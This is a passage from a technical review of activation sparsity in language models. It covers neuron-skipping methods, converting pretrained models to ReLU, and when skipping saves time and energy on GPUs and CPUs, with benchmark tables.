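| 50% | 6.67 | not tested | 63.4 | not tested |
| 65% | 9.06 | not tested | 52.6 | not tested |

CATS's performance collapses at 40% sparsity because it can skip weights in only two of the seven matrices in each block. To reach 40% overall in Llama-2-7B, it has to set 89.7% of the neurons to zero, far more than Lee and colleagues found safe. TEAL spreads the same sparsity across all seven matrices.

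CATS also selects neurons by gate value alone. Suppose one neuron has a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 10, and a second has a gate value of 0.2 and an up value of 0.5. Multiplying the two values gives 1 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second. With a threshold of 0.15, CATS drops the first neuron and keeps the second, even though the first has the larger product.

Larger models tolerate more skipping. At 65% sparsity, Llama-2-70B lost 3.4 points on the six tasks, compared with 15.5 for Llama-3-8B. TEAL's best speedups for a single user were 1.53 times at 40% sparsity and 1.8 times at 50%. Reading half the weights could at most double the speed. On the faster of the two GPUs tested, the best speedup at 50% was 1.45 times.

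### Predicting the sign of the gate

If a gated layer uses ReLU, a predictor only has to determine whether each gate input is positive. SVDP, the method of Serbin and colleagues, estimates this from the model's own weights. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to approximate the gate matrix as the product of two thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers. With a rank of 256, the first matrix reduces the token's 4,096 coordinates to 256 numbers, and the second uses those to estimate all the gate inputs.

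The estimates separate active from inactive neurons well, but zero is the wrong place to draw the line, because the approximation shifts the values. SVDP therefore gives every neuron its own threshold. The sum over neurons shows what a mistake costs: leaving out neuron $i$ removes exactly $h_i w_i$ from the output, which causes a squared error of

$$h_i^2\,\lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

A calibration procedure adds up this error over sample text and repeatedly raises whichever threshold adds the least error, until the predictor skips the desired share of neurons. Neurons with small output weights can therefore get higher thresholds than neurons with large ones. The whole preparation uses about 20,000 tokens and takes about ten minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Serbin and colleagues needed about three hours to train Deja Vu-style predictors.

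SVDP also corrects some of its own errors. The program computes the gate only for the neurons that the predictor marks as active, and drops those whose gate turns out to be zero before it reads the other two matrices. For a layer of width $d$ with $D$ neurons, and a predictor of rank $r$, the number of multiplications per token is

$$r(d+D) + (1-s)\,dD + 2(1-s')\,dD$$

where $s$ is the share of neurons that the predictor rules out and $s'$ the share ruled out after the gate has been checked. In ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, with $d = 4{,}096$, $D = 11{,}008$, $r = 256$, $s = 0.5$ and $s' = 0.9$, the three terms are about 4, 23 and 9 million. A complete layer needs 135 million, or 3.8 times as many. The predictor can be cautious and rule out only half the neurons, because the check on the gate finds most of the remaining zeros.

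At this setting, the whole model ran 1.64 times as fast, and its average over eight benchmarks fell from 38.9 to 38.8. The thresholds did much to prevent a larger drop. With the same rank but thresholds of zero, the average was 31.0. Deja Vu's predictors gave the same speedup with an average of 33.4, while PowerInfer, which also uses trained predictors, averaged 37.9 and ran 1.63 times as fast.

A small drop in the average score can still include a large drop on one test. In a second model, TurboSparse-Mistral-Instruct, the most aggressive setting gave a speedup of 1.84 times and lowered the average by 0.9 points. But the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 48.6 to 39.2, while the programming score rose by three points.

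All these models use ReLU in their gates, and about 90% of their neurons are inactive. When Serbin and colleagues applied SVDP to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which uses SiLU, the average score fell from 63.9 to 60.3 with only 25% of the neurons predicted inactive, and the programming score fell from 61.0 to 49.4. SiLU gives a nonzero output for negative inputs, so skipping a neuron can change the result even when the sign of its input is predicted correctly.

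### Turning groups of neurons into experts

*Vortex* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats mixture-of-experts models as a coarse form of contextual sparsity, in which the model skips large blocks instead of single activations. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) groups the neurons in a trained model's feed-forward layers into experts without changing any weights.

A feedforward layer's output is a sum over its hidden neurons, so their order doesn't matter. One can rearrange the neurons, along with their input and output weights, and divide them into groups called experts. Running every expert gives exactly the same output as before. Running only some omits the contributions of active neurons in the others, so a good grouping puts neurons that fire together in the same expert.

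Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with T5, a ReLU model from Google that they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. In the 700-million-parameter version, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. They divided each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 groups of 32 and trained a small router to predict the total activation in each group. They tried grouping the neurons by their original, arbitrary order, by the similarity of their input weights, and by how often they fired together on the training data.

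The table shows accuracy when a fifth of the groups run. "Ideal choice" means that the researchers computed the whole layer first and kept the most active groups, which saves no computation but removes the router's errors. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

| Grouping | MNLI, ideal choice | MNLI, trained router | RACE, ideal choice | RACE, trained router |
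|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete model) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Arbitrary | 87.3 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Similar input weights | 88.8 | 87.5 | 80.9 | 78.7 |
| Firing together | 89.1 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 79.0 |

Accuracy falls by only about two points when neurons are grouped arbitrarily and a fifth of the groups are run, provided those groups are chosen ideally. This is surprising because the omitted groups include many active neurons. If 5% of the neurons are active and scattered at random, about 81% of the groups contain at least one of them, so running a fifth of the groups leaves out most groups with some activity. The most strongly active neurons seem to be enough for these tasks, so good accuracy after grouping is weak evidence that the groups are natural parts of the network.

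How the neurons are grouped matters more when a router has to choose which groups to run. Grouping neurons that fire together scores about three to four points higher than grouping them arbitrarily, probably because the router can predict the activity of such groups more easily. But grouping neurons with similar input weights works about as well, so the results don't show that there is one correct way to divide the layer. The original network has no boundaries between groups either, because its activation function acts on each neuron separately and its output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

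Across the models and tasks, using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights preserved over 95% of the original performance. With a quarter of those weights, the 700-million-parameter T5 ran about twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

The groups also differed in how often they ran. In the smallest T5 model, which used a fifth of its groups for each input, the router selected some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs that activated a rarely used group resembled one another, while those that activated a common group were hardly more alike than inputs in general. Zhang and colleagues concluded that trained layers contain both general and specialised groups. This division resembles the one between shared and routed experts in DeepSeekMoE, although T5 was not designed to have it.

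## Why convert a pretrained model back to ReLU?

Methods that skip neurons work best on models that use ReLU, but most recent models don't use it. ReLU conversion, also called relufication, replaces a trained model's activation function with ReLU and then trains the model a little longer so that it can adapt. This takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

### Why models moved away from ReLU

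The original transformer used ReLU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2023) attributes the later popularity of GELU and SiLU to slightly faster training and slightly better final accuracy. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze et al., 2025) suggests a reason for the better accuracy. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a neuron gets no training signal from any token that gives it a negative input. GELU and SiLU have a nonzero slope almost everywhere, so the neuron can still learn from those tokens.

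The same slope is what removes the exact zeros. Mirzadeh and colleagues write all these functions as one family:

$$f_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z)$$

The function $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, is SiLU when $\beta = 1$, is close to GELU when $\beta = 1.7$, and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. For an input of −1, it gives −0.27 with $\beta = 1$, −0.15 with $\beta = 1.7$, and −0.0003 with $\beta = 8$. Because $\sigma$ is always positive, the output is exactly zero only if the input is. In Llama 7B, 0% of the activation function's outputs are zero, and in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, 1% are, probably because computers round the tiniest outputs to zero.

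Researchers disagree about how much the smooth functions improve quality. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with each of four values of $\beta$, one of which gives ReLU, and found very similar performance. They concede that GELU and SiLU sometimes perform slightly better and that ReLU may need somewhat longer training to match them.

Later comparisons favour the smooth functions a little more. Lomeli and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.122 with SiLU and 2.161 with ReLU at 1.5 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the losses were 1.974 with SiLU and 2.043 with ReLU. In the small models of *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025), ReLU also learned more slowly and ended slightly behind. But *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) found a difference of only 0.2% between gated layers with ReLU and with SiLU. ReLU probably reduces quality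 somewhat, but how much seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

### The two stages of conversion

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted models in two stages. In the first, they replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layers with ReLU and trained the model on 30 billion tokens of web text. Many neurons then output exactly zero, so a program can skip parts of the down projection.

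The attention layers and the first half of each feed-forward layer still receive inputs without zeros. These inputs come from normalisation layers, which rescale the token's vector. In stage two, the researchers added a ReLU after each normalisation layer, so that these inputs contain zeros too, and trained on 50 billion tokens. The added ReLUs act on coordinates of the residual stream, which no activation function had acted on before.

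Accuracy in the table is an average over nine tasks, with no examples in the prompt. The totals imply that a multiplication and the addition after it count as one operation. The OPT models already used ReLU, so they skip stage one.

| Model | Version | Zeros among neurons | Zeros in attention input | Zeros in feed-forward input | Operations per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Original | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6.6 billion | 66.8% |
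| | Stage one | 94% | 0% | 0% | 4.1 billion | 65.2% |
| | Stage two | 95% | 56% | 56% | 2.2 billion | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B | Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.6 billion | 68.4% |
| | Stage one | 62% | 0% | 0% | 4.8 billion | 67.1% |
| | Stage two | 65% | 51% | 67% | 2.9 billion | 66.4% |
| OPT 6.7B | Original | 97% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 billion | 59.8% |
| | Stage two | 97% | 50% | 40% | 2.8 billion | 58.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | Original | 96% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 billion | 54.5% |
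| | Stage two | 96% | 50% | 35% | 1.1 billion | 53.1% |

Falcon used a third of its original operations after the conversion and lost two points of accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply right after each change and recovered quickly, though not completely, during the extra training.

Part of the remaining loss may come from the extra training, because the new data differed from the original. To check this, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained versions of each model with different activation functions and compared them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama scored 35.1% with SiLU, 35.9% with GELU and just under 35% with ReLU. Falcon scored between 26% and 28%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options to be very informative.

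For OPT, conversion was a better way to save computation than using a smaller model. The converted 6.7-billion-parameter model scored over two points higher than would be expected of an ordinary OPT model with the same number of operations, based on the trend across OPT sizes.

### Shifting the cutoff

After stage one, 94% of Falcon's neurons are zero but only 62% of Llama's, because far more of Llama's pre-activations, the values that enter the activation function, were positive before the extra training. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that this training barely changed the distribution of pre-activations, so one can estimate a converted model's sparsity before training it further.

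It also suggests a way to get more zeros. If the distribution stays where it is, one can move the cutoff instead. Shifted ReLU subtracts a constant $b$ first:

$$f(z) = \max(0,\, z - b)$$

With $b = 1$, pre-activations of −2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3 become 0, 0, 0 and 2, whereas ordinary ReLU would leave the last three unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated that $b = 1$ would set about 95% of Llama's neurons to zero. They reported nearly the same accuracy as with ordinary ReLU.

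Others did not get this result. Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, tuned the shift for the best accuracy on Llama 2 7B and got only 69.6% zeros, compared with 66.0% for ordinary ReLU. Their shift of 0.1 explains part of the difference from the earlier result, but they also failed to reproduce the stable sparsity that Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported during training. Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, measured 71% in a Llama model with shifted ReLU.

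### Squared ReLU

*ReLU² Wins* mainly compares models trained from scratch. Zhang, Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one each with SwiGLU, ReGLU, plain ReLU and squared ReLU ($\max(0, z)^2$). Plain ReLU trailed throughout, while the other three finished close together.

Squaring makes no additional zeros for a given set of inputs, but it widens the gap between large and small values. Inputs of 3 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 30, and their squares by a factor of 900. More neurons therefore become small enough to ignore. To decide which ones, Zhang, Song and colleagues look at the length of each neuron's contribution to the output, $h_i w_i$, and call a neuron inactive if this length is below a threshold. If $D$ is the set of inactive neurons, the relative error from leaving them out is

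$$\frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in D} h_i w_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) \right\rVert}$$

In all four models, performance held up until this error reached about 0.2 and then fell. The squared-ReLU model could leave out 95% of its neurons before the error reached 0.2. At the same sparsity, the error with plain ReLU or ReGLU was nearly twice as large. At close to 90% sparsity, the squared-ReLU model lost less than 0.1% of its performance.

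Many of a model's neurons can contribute little to its output even if their activations aren't exactly zero. Llama 2 7B, which uses SiLU, lost only about 1% of its performance when researchers left out the 70% of neurons with the smallest contributions, and over 5% when they left out 95%. But they computed every neuron before choosing which to leave out, so the test saved no computation.

Zhang, Song and colleagues also converted Llama 2 models of several sizes to ReGLU with further training. The larger the converted model, the more neurons it could do without. The original SwiGLU versions showed no such trend.

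### ProSparse and TurboSparse

Replacing SiLU with ReLU in a gated Llama model leaves about a third of the neurons active. ProSparse and TurboSparse use different methods to reduce the active share to about a tenth.

ProSparse, the method of Song, Han and colleagues, starts with the same swap as stage one. It then adds a penalty on the size of the neurons' values, which pushes more of them to zero. The penalty rises in stages to give the model time to adapt. A constant penalty gave similar sparsity in Llama 2 7B but an average score two points lower. Finally, ProSparse sets every gate value below a small positive threshold to zero and, unlike shifted ReLU, leaves the values above the threshold unchanged. This step added only about one percentage point of sparsity.

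TurboSparse, by Song, Xie and colleagues, changes the activation function further. Ordinary conversion applies ReLU only to the gate value $g_i$. TurboSparse also applies it to the up value $u_i$, a combination called dReLU:

$$h_i = \max(0, g_i)\,\max(0, u_i)$$

A neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3 outputs −6 under ReGLU and 0 under dReLU. Switching to dReLU is a more drastic change than replacing SiLU with ReLU, because it can set large values to zero.

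Song, Xie and colleagues tested whether dReLU harms learning by training two models with 300 million parameters from scratch, one with dReLU and one with SwiGLU. Perplexity was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SwiGLU. When they kept only the largest 10% of neuron values, perplexity rose to 29.19 with dReLU and to 112.36 with SwiGLU. They then converted two larger models from Mistral AI, including Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model.

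The two methods used different benchmarks, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Starting model | Further training | Zeros among neurons | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSparse | MiniCPM-1B | 473 billion tokens | 87.9% | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| ProSparse | Llama 2 7B | 34.6 billion tokens | 89.3% | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| ProSparse | Llama 2 13B | 134 billion tokens | 88.8% | 44.1 | 44.9 |
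| TurboSparse | Mistral 7B | 150 billion tokens | 90% | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| TurboSparse | Mixtral 47B | 150 billion tokens | 85% in each active expert | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The figure for MiniCPM includes the last stages of its ordinary training. In Mixtral, the router selects two of eight experts for each token, and 15% of the neurons in those experts are active, so a token uses about 4% of the expert neurons in a layer.

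### Does conversion reduce accuracy?

Every average in the table rises after conversion, but the converted models were also trained on new data that the originals never received, including examples of questions with good answers. The higher averages therefore can't rule out that conversion itself hurts performance.

A fairer comparison for ProSparse is with a Llama 2 7B that Song, Han and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens with ordinary ReLU and no penalty. After 34.6 billion tokens, the ordinary ReLU model averaged 41.4 and ProSparse averaged 38.5. After 89 billion tokens, with a more gradual penalty for ProSparse, they averaged 41.5 and 40.7. So going from about 65% to nearly 90% zeros lowered the average by about three points with the shorter training and about one with the longer. In the shorter run, accuracy fell much further on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about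 a text, from 76.0% to 62.5%.

Much of TurboSparse's improvement in test scores comes from GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. After conversion, Song, Xie and colleagues trained the models on instruction data that included such problems, and Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 40.2 to 50.8. Its average on the other tests barely changed, from 66.1 before conversion to 66.2 after. Mixtral improved on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but got slightly worse on the other four tests. The researchers say that the limited training left some deficiencies.

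These results suggest that conversion can keep most of a model's ability, and that the claimed improvements come mostly from the new data. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) similarly concludes that the TurboSparse models recover most of the original performance, but that they are sparse only in the feed-forward layers.

### The cost of retraining

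Conversion needs far more preparation than the threshold methods, some of which take minutes. ProSparse used eight A100 GPUs for about ten days to convert the 7-billion-parameter model, and 32 A100s for 20 to 30 days to convert the 13-billion-parameter one.

Advocates reply that a developer does the extra training once and saves computation on every token afterwards. The extra training is also small compared with the original training: TurboSparse used 150 billion tokens, 1% of the 15 trillion that some recent models use. This argument is strongest for a model that will serve many users, and weaker for someone who wants to run a downloaded model on a laptop and would first have to rent a cluster to convert it.

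A developer who plans for ReLU from the start can avoid the extra training run. Lomeli and colleagues trained models in which each negative input went randomly through either SiLU or ReLU, then used only ReLU for the last 5% of training. Their best 3-billion-parameter version had a validation loss of 1.992, which closes about three quarters of the gap between ReLU and SiLU without any additional training tokens.

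### Neurons that never fire

A ReLU neuron whose input is negative for every token can die, like the gating units that Bengio and his co-authors studied. High sparsity doesn't imply that neurons have died, because a neuron that is off for 97% of tokens still learns from the other 3%.

Converted models have some protection against dead neurons, because their neurons learned under a smooth activation function and their pre-activations barely change after conversion. A neuron that had positive pre-activations for some tokens before conversion will probably still have them. A neuron whose pre-activations were always negative dies as soon as ReLU replaces the smooth function, and the model loses the small values it used to contribute.

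Counting unused neurons over a short text overstates how many are never used. In OPT 6.7B, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half the neurons stayed at zero throughout the first 150 tokens. If each token activated a random 3% of neurons, only about 1% would still be unused by then. Consecutive tokens evidently reuse the same neurons, so many of the unused ones may activate in texts on other subjects.

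*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Early training tends to push weights in a negative direction, even on random data. With ReLU, this alone made nearly 90% of activations zero in a very small language model. In experiments that controlled the sparsity of several small networks, performance was stable up to about 70% sparsity and then dropped sharply. ProSparse and TurboSparse went well beyond 70% with modest losses, so the limit doesn't seem to apply to larger models that have time to adapt.

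### Which current models use ReLU?

The conversions described here all start from models released in 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published a conversion of a widely used model from 2025 or 2026. When Serbin and colleagues tested their predictor in 2026, they still used ProSparse's Llama 2 and TurboSparse's Mistral as their ReLU models.

Most developers have stayed with SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) still describes as the most widely adopted gated layer.

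The main exception is Nvidia, whose Nemotron models use squared ReLU from the start of training and so need no conversion. *Nemotron-H* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) use it in their feed-forward layers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion per token, applies it inside the experts, so the model produces exact zeros within the experts that a router has selected.

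Squared ReLU may also become less competitive as models grow. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares it with SwiGLU in nGPT, a transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower but had a lower training loss, and the gap in loss grew with scale to about 1%. The paper recommends SwiGLU as the default for that architecture.

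## When does skipping save time and energy on real hardware?

A chip can fetch weights and multiply with them at the same time, so the slower step determines how long the job takes. A job is memory-bound if fetching is slower and compute-bound if arithmetic is slower. Skipping saves time only if it shortens the slower step.

The earlier example layer has 134 million weights, which occupy 268 megabytes. If a GPU can fetch 2 trillion bytes per second and perform 500 trillion operations per second, fetching the layer takes 134 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about half a microsecond. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for weights. The two times are equal when 250 tokens share one fetch. With 2,048 tokens, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds, about eight times as long as the fetch.

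*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two stages in running a language model. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which is typically compute-bound. During decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, which is typically memory-bound. Skipping therefore has to reduce arithmetic to speed up prefill, and memory fetching to speed up decoding.

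### Why GPUs favour dense blocks

GPUs are fastest at dense matrix multiplication. Their tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a block takes just as long when half its entries are zero as when none are. To benefit from scattered zeros, a program has to find the nonzero values, record their positions and gather the matching weights, usually on slower general-purpose circuits.

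This extra work can cancel the saving. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that official sparse routines often run slower than dense ones on modern GPUs, although they do far less arithmetic. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) reports that when multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a vector on a CPU, standard sparse routines were faster than dense multiplication only when more than 87% of the matrix was zero.

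Song, Mi and colleagues' own CPU routine was already faster with less than 10% zeros, because it skips whole neurons. A neuron's weights form a complete row or column, so the routine needs only one check per neuron and can read each active neuron's weights as one block. Experts are larger still, and once a router has selected one, the GPU can run it as an ordinary dense network.

### The batching problem

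To use each fetch for more than one token, providers process requests from many users together, in a batch. Different tokens use different neurons, however, and the program has to fetch every neuron that at least one of them needs. If each token uses a share $p$ of the neurons, independently of the others, then $B$ tokens together need a share of

$$1 - (1-p)^B$$

The same formula gives the share of experts that a batch needs.

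| Tokens processed together | Neurons needed, at 5% per token | Experts needed, at 8 of 128 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 8 | 34% | 40% |
| 32 | 81% | 87% |
| 64 | 96% | 98% |

Skipping avoids 95% of the memory traffic for one token but 19% for 32 tokens. A 19% reduction could make a memory-bound layer at most 1.23 times as fast, not counting the time spent predicting which neurons to skip.

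In principle, each token still needs only 5% of the multiplications. But the simplest way to keep the tensor cores busy is to run every neuron in the combined set for every token in the batch, which also loses most of the arithmetic saving. Shan and colleagues similarly note that a program can skip only the positions that are pruned for every token in the batch. They conclude that on existing hardware this limits the practical benefit to processing one token at a time.

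The calculation assumes that tokens activate neurons independently and that all neurons are active equally often, but neither assumption is true. In one feed-forward layer of OPT-30B, Song, Mi and colleagues found that 26% of the neurons produced 80% of the activations. If a layer has this imbalance and each token still uses 5% of the layer's neurons on average, each neuron in the more active group is active for about 15% of tokens and each of the others for about 1.4%. A batch of 8 tokens then needs 27% of the neurons instead of 34%, and a batch of 32 needs 52% instead of 81%. If all the tokens used exactly the same neurons, the share would stay at 5% for any batch size.

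Tokens from the same text tend to activate more of the same neurons, but a batch in the decoding stage usually contains one token from each of many unrelated conversations, which limits the benefit. Shrestha and colleagues found that a token activates fewer than 1% of the neurons in the early layers of OPT-66B, so the share activated by at least one token in the batch stays low there even when the batch is large. In deeper layers, that share grows much faster with batch size.

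### What batching does to experts

Mixture-of-experts models still save arithmetic when tokens are batched, because the program can sort the tokens by expert and run each expert only on its own tokens, but their memory traffic grows with the batch. With 32 tokens and 8 of 128 experts per token, the router makes 256 selections, spread over about 112 experts. Each expert the chip fetches is used for only two to three tokens on average, whereas the weights of an ordinary layer would be used for all 32. The batch would need 512 tokens for each expert to process 32 on average.

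The saving therefore changes with batch size. For a single user, the chip fetches only 6% of the expert weights per token, while a very large batch benefits because each token needs only 6% of the expert arithmetic. At intermediate batch sizes, the chip fetches nearly all the experts but does little computation with each. Correlated tokens would use fewer experts, but load balancing counteracts this by spreading tokens evenly across the experts.

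Some of the work of training also grows with the total number of parameters. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that in their early tests at the Allen Institute for AI, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token barely changed. The system still had to store every expert, combine its gradients across GPUs and update its weights. Their older software, designed for dense models, also gathered and released the weights for every small batch.

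The new system keeps each expert on its assigned GPU and sends the tokens there. It can train models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. But it still has to move tokens between chips and handle uneven loads, so the number of active parameters alone is a poor guide to the time and energy needed to train such a model.

### PowerInfer: frequently used neurons on the GPU

Differences in how often neurons activate are most useful when a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. The RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, has 24 gigabytes, enough for about 37% of a 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. The program llama.cpp splits such a model by assigning some whole layers to the GPU and the rest to the CPU. Song, Mi and colleagues found that the CPU then accounted for 98% of the computing time.

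PowerInfer divides each layer by neuron instead. Ahead of time, it counts how often each neuron is active on general text, then places the frequently active "hot" neurons on the GPU and the "cold" ones in the computer's main memory. At run time, small predictors like those of Deja Vu select the neurons likely to be active. The GPU and CPU each compute their share, and the GPU adds the results. The cold neurons' weights stay in main memory because, for small batches, sending them to the GPU would take longer than doing the computation on the CPU.

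This placement works only if the same neurons remain the most active when the subject changes. Song, Mi and colleagues compared several kinds of task and found that the most active 20% of neurons overlapped by more than 90% between tasks.

On a PC with an RTX 4090, PowerInfer generated 8.3 tokens per second on average, about seven times as many as llama.cpp. The largest gain was 11.7 times, for a version of Falcon-40B with ReLU. For that model, Song, Mi and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

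| Version | Speed relative to llama.cpp |
|---|---|
| Skip inactive neurons, but keep whole layers on one processor | 3.3 times |
| Also split each layer between GPU and CPU, at random | 7.8 times |
| Also choose the placement by activation frequency | 11.7 times |

Skipping alone made the model 3.3 times as fast. The rest of the 11.7-fold speedup came from moving work from a slow processor to a fast one, so the total is little help in estimating what skipping would save on a GPU that holds the whole model.

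The method also depends on exact zeros. Models with SwiGLU ran only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. For long prompts, whose tokens together activate all the neurons, PowerInfer switches to dense computation. Its advantage shrinks in larger batches, although Falcon-40B was still 4.4 times as fast as with llama.cpp at a batch size of 32. Shrestha and colleagues point out that in such tests the CPU and its connection to the GPU already slow down the baseline.

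### Polar Sparsity: skipping attention heads in large batches

A data centre can keep the whole model on its GPUs and serve many users at once. Skipping neurons then saves less as the batch grows, and Shrestha and colleagues looked for savings in the attention layers instead.

To predict the next token, each attention head reads stored vectors for all the earlier tokens in the same text. Users share the model's weights but not these vectors. In a larger batch, each fetch of the weights therefore serves more users, but the amount of vector data to read grows in proportion to the number of users and the length of their texts, so attention eventually takes most of the time.

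Polar Sparsity trains a small router in each attention layer to predict which heads will produce the largest outputs for each text. It reads the stored vectors for those heads only. Each text has its own vectors, so its selection of heads doesn't add work for the other texts, and the saving doesn't shrink as the batch grows. The method still computes and stores the new vectors for all heads, because a later token may need the ones the current token skips. It runs all heads in the first layer, which is particularly important to the output.

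With Polar Sparsity and 30% of its attention heads active, OPT-66B generated up to 2.2 times as many tokens per second as the full model, and about twice as many as with Deja Vu-style skipping. At a batch size of one, Polar Sparsity had no clear advantage over ordinary neuron skipping. Llama 2 7B ran up to 1.85 times as fast with half its heads active. Llama 3.1 70B needed 62.5% of its attention active and ran about 1.5 times as fast.

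Accuracy fell slightly on average and much more on some tests. Across nine tasks, OPT-66B dropped from 57.0% to 56.0% and Llama 2 7B from 60.8% to 59.4%. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. The Llama models' gains come entirely from attention, since the researchers left those models' feed-forward layers dense. For OPT they also skipped neurons, mostly in the early layers, where the combined share of active neurons stays small.

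### The Sakana AI and Nvidia study

Cetin and colleagues tested whether skipping neurons can also save time when a GPU processes thousands of tokens at once. In this compute-bound setting, dense multiplication is at its fastest and hardest to beat.

They trained models from scratch with ReLU in the gate and added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the average size of the neurons' values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{LMD}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{D}\left|h^{(l)}_{m,n}\right|$$

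Here $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ the number of tokens and $D$ the number of neurons per layer. ProSparse uses a similar penalty to convert pretrained models.

The researchers tried eight values of $\lambda$ on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons were active for each token. With the recommended value, 0.00002, only 29 were active, so 99.5% of activations were zero. The average score on seven tasks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it. Increasing $\lambda$ to 0.00003 lowered the score to 44.8%.

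### How the sparse format works

Like CATS, this method computes the gate in full and then skips most of the other two matrices. Skipping helps only if the method can pass the positions of the active neurons to the next step with little overhead.

An established format called ELLPACK moves the nonzero values in each row to the front, together with their positions. This suits GPUs poorly because they divide a large multiplication into tiles and compute them separately, so no single tile has all the values for a token. Packing a complete row requires either synchronizing the tiles or running a second program that reads all the results again.

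Cetin and colleagues' format, TwELL, packs the values within each tile. In the main tests, a tile covers 256 neurons and has 32 slots, one for the number of active neurons and 31 for their values and positions. A layer with 5,632 neurons has 22 tiles, so 29 active neurons average about 1.3 per tile. The program that computes the gate can pack each tile before writing anything to main memory.

A second program then goes through each token's active neurons. For each neuron, it reads the matching column of the up projection and row of the down projection and adds the neuron's contribution to the output. Because it handles each token separately, it avoids the extra arithmetic of computing every token in a batch with the combined set of active neurons.

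Training needs a different format, because the programs must keep activations for the backward pass and a few tokens activate far more neurons than average. Cetin and colleagues store most tokens' activations in compact rows with room for 128 values, and the rest in a dense table. The backward pass reuses this stored pattern, which saves memory and arithmetic.

### What the models saved

The table compares models trained without the penalty, which run on ordinary dense programs, with models trained with $\lambda$ = 0.00002, which use the sparse ones. Forward speed is the number of input tokens per millisecond on H100 GPUs.

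| Parameters | Average score | Forward speed | Energy per token (millijoules) | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% → 40.4% | 410 → 480 (+17.0%) | 1.63 → 1.43 (−11.8%) | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% → 44.7% | 185 → 219 (+18.1%) | 3.71 → 3.17 (−14.6%) | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% → 46.2% | 119 → 141 (+18.8%) | 5.73 → 4.87 (−15.0%) | +11.6% | −28.1% |
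| 2 billion | 49.1% → 48.8% | 87.8 → 106 (+20.5%) | 7.85 → 6.51 (−17.0%) | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The average number of active neurons fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, so all four models had over 99% sparsity. The sparse version of the largest model used more memory because it trained on larger batches, and the larger batches also account for some of its faster training.

The 2-billion-parameter model skips more than 99% of its neurons but runs only 20.5% faster, partly because the gate and the attention layers still run in full. By a rough count, skipping removes about 40% of the model's multiplications, which could make it 1.7 times as fast if every multiplication took equally long. It was actually 1.2 times as fast because the multiplications that remain in the sparse part run less efficiently.

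Energy use fell mainly because the work finished sooner. A 20.5% speed increase means 17% less time per token, which matches the reduction in energy, so the GPU's average power draw hardly changed. The figures vary somewhat between measurements. In another comparison with the same settings, the energy saving for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 12.1% instead of 15.0%.

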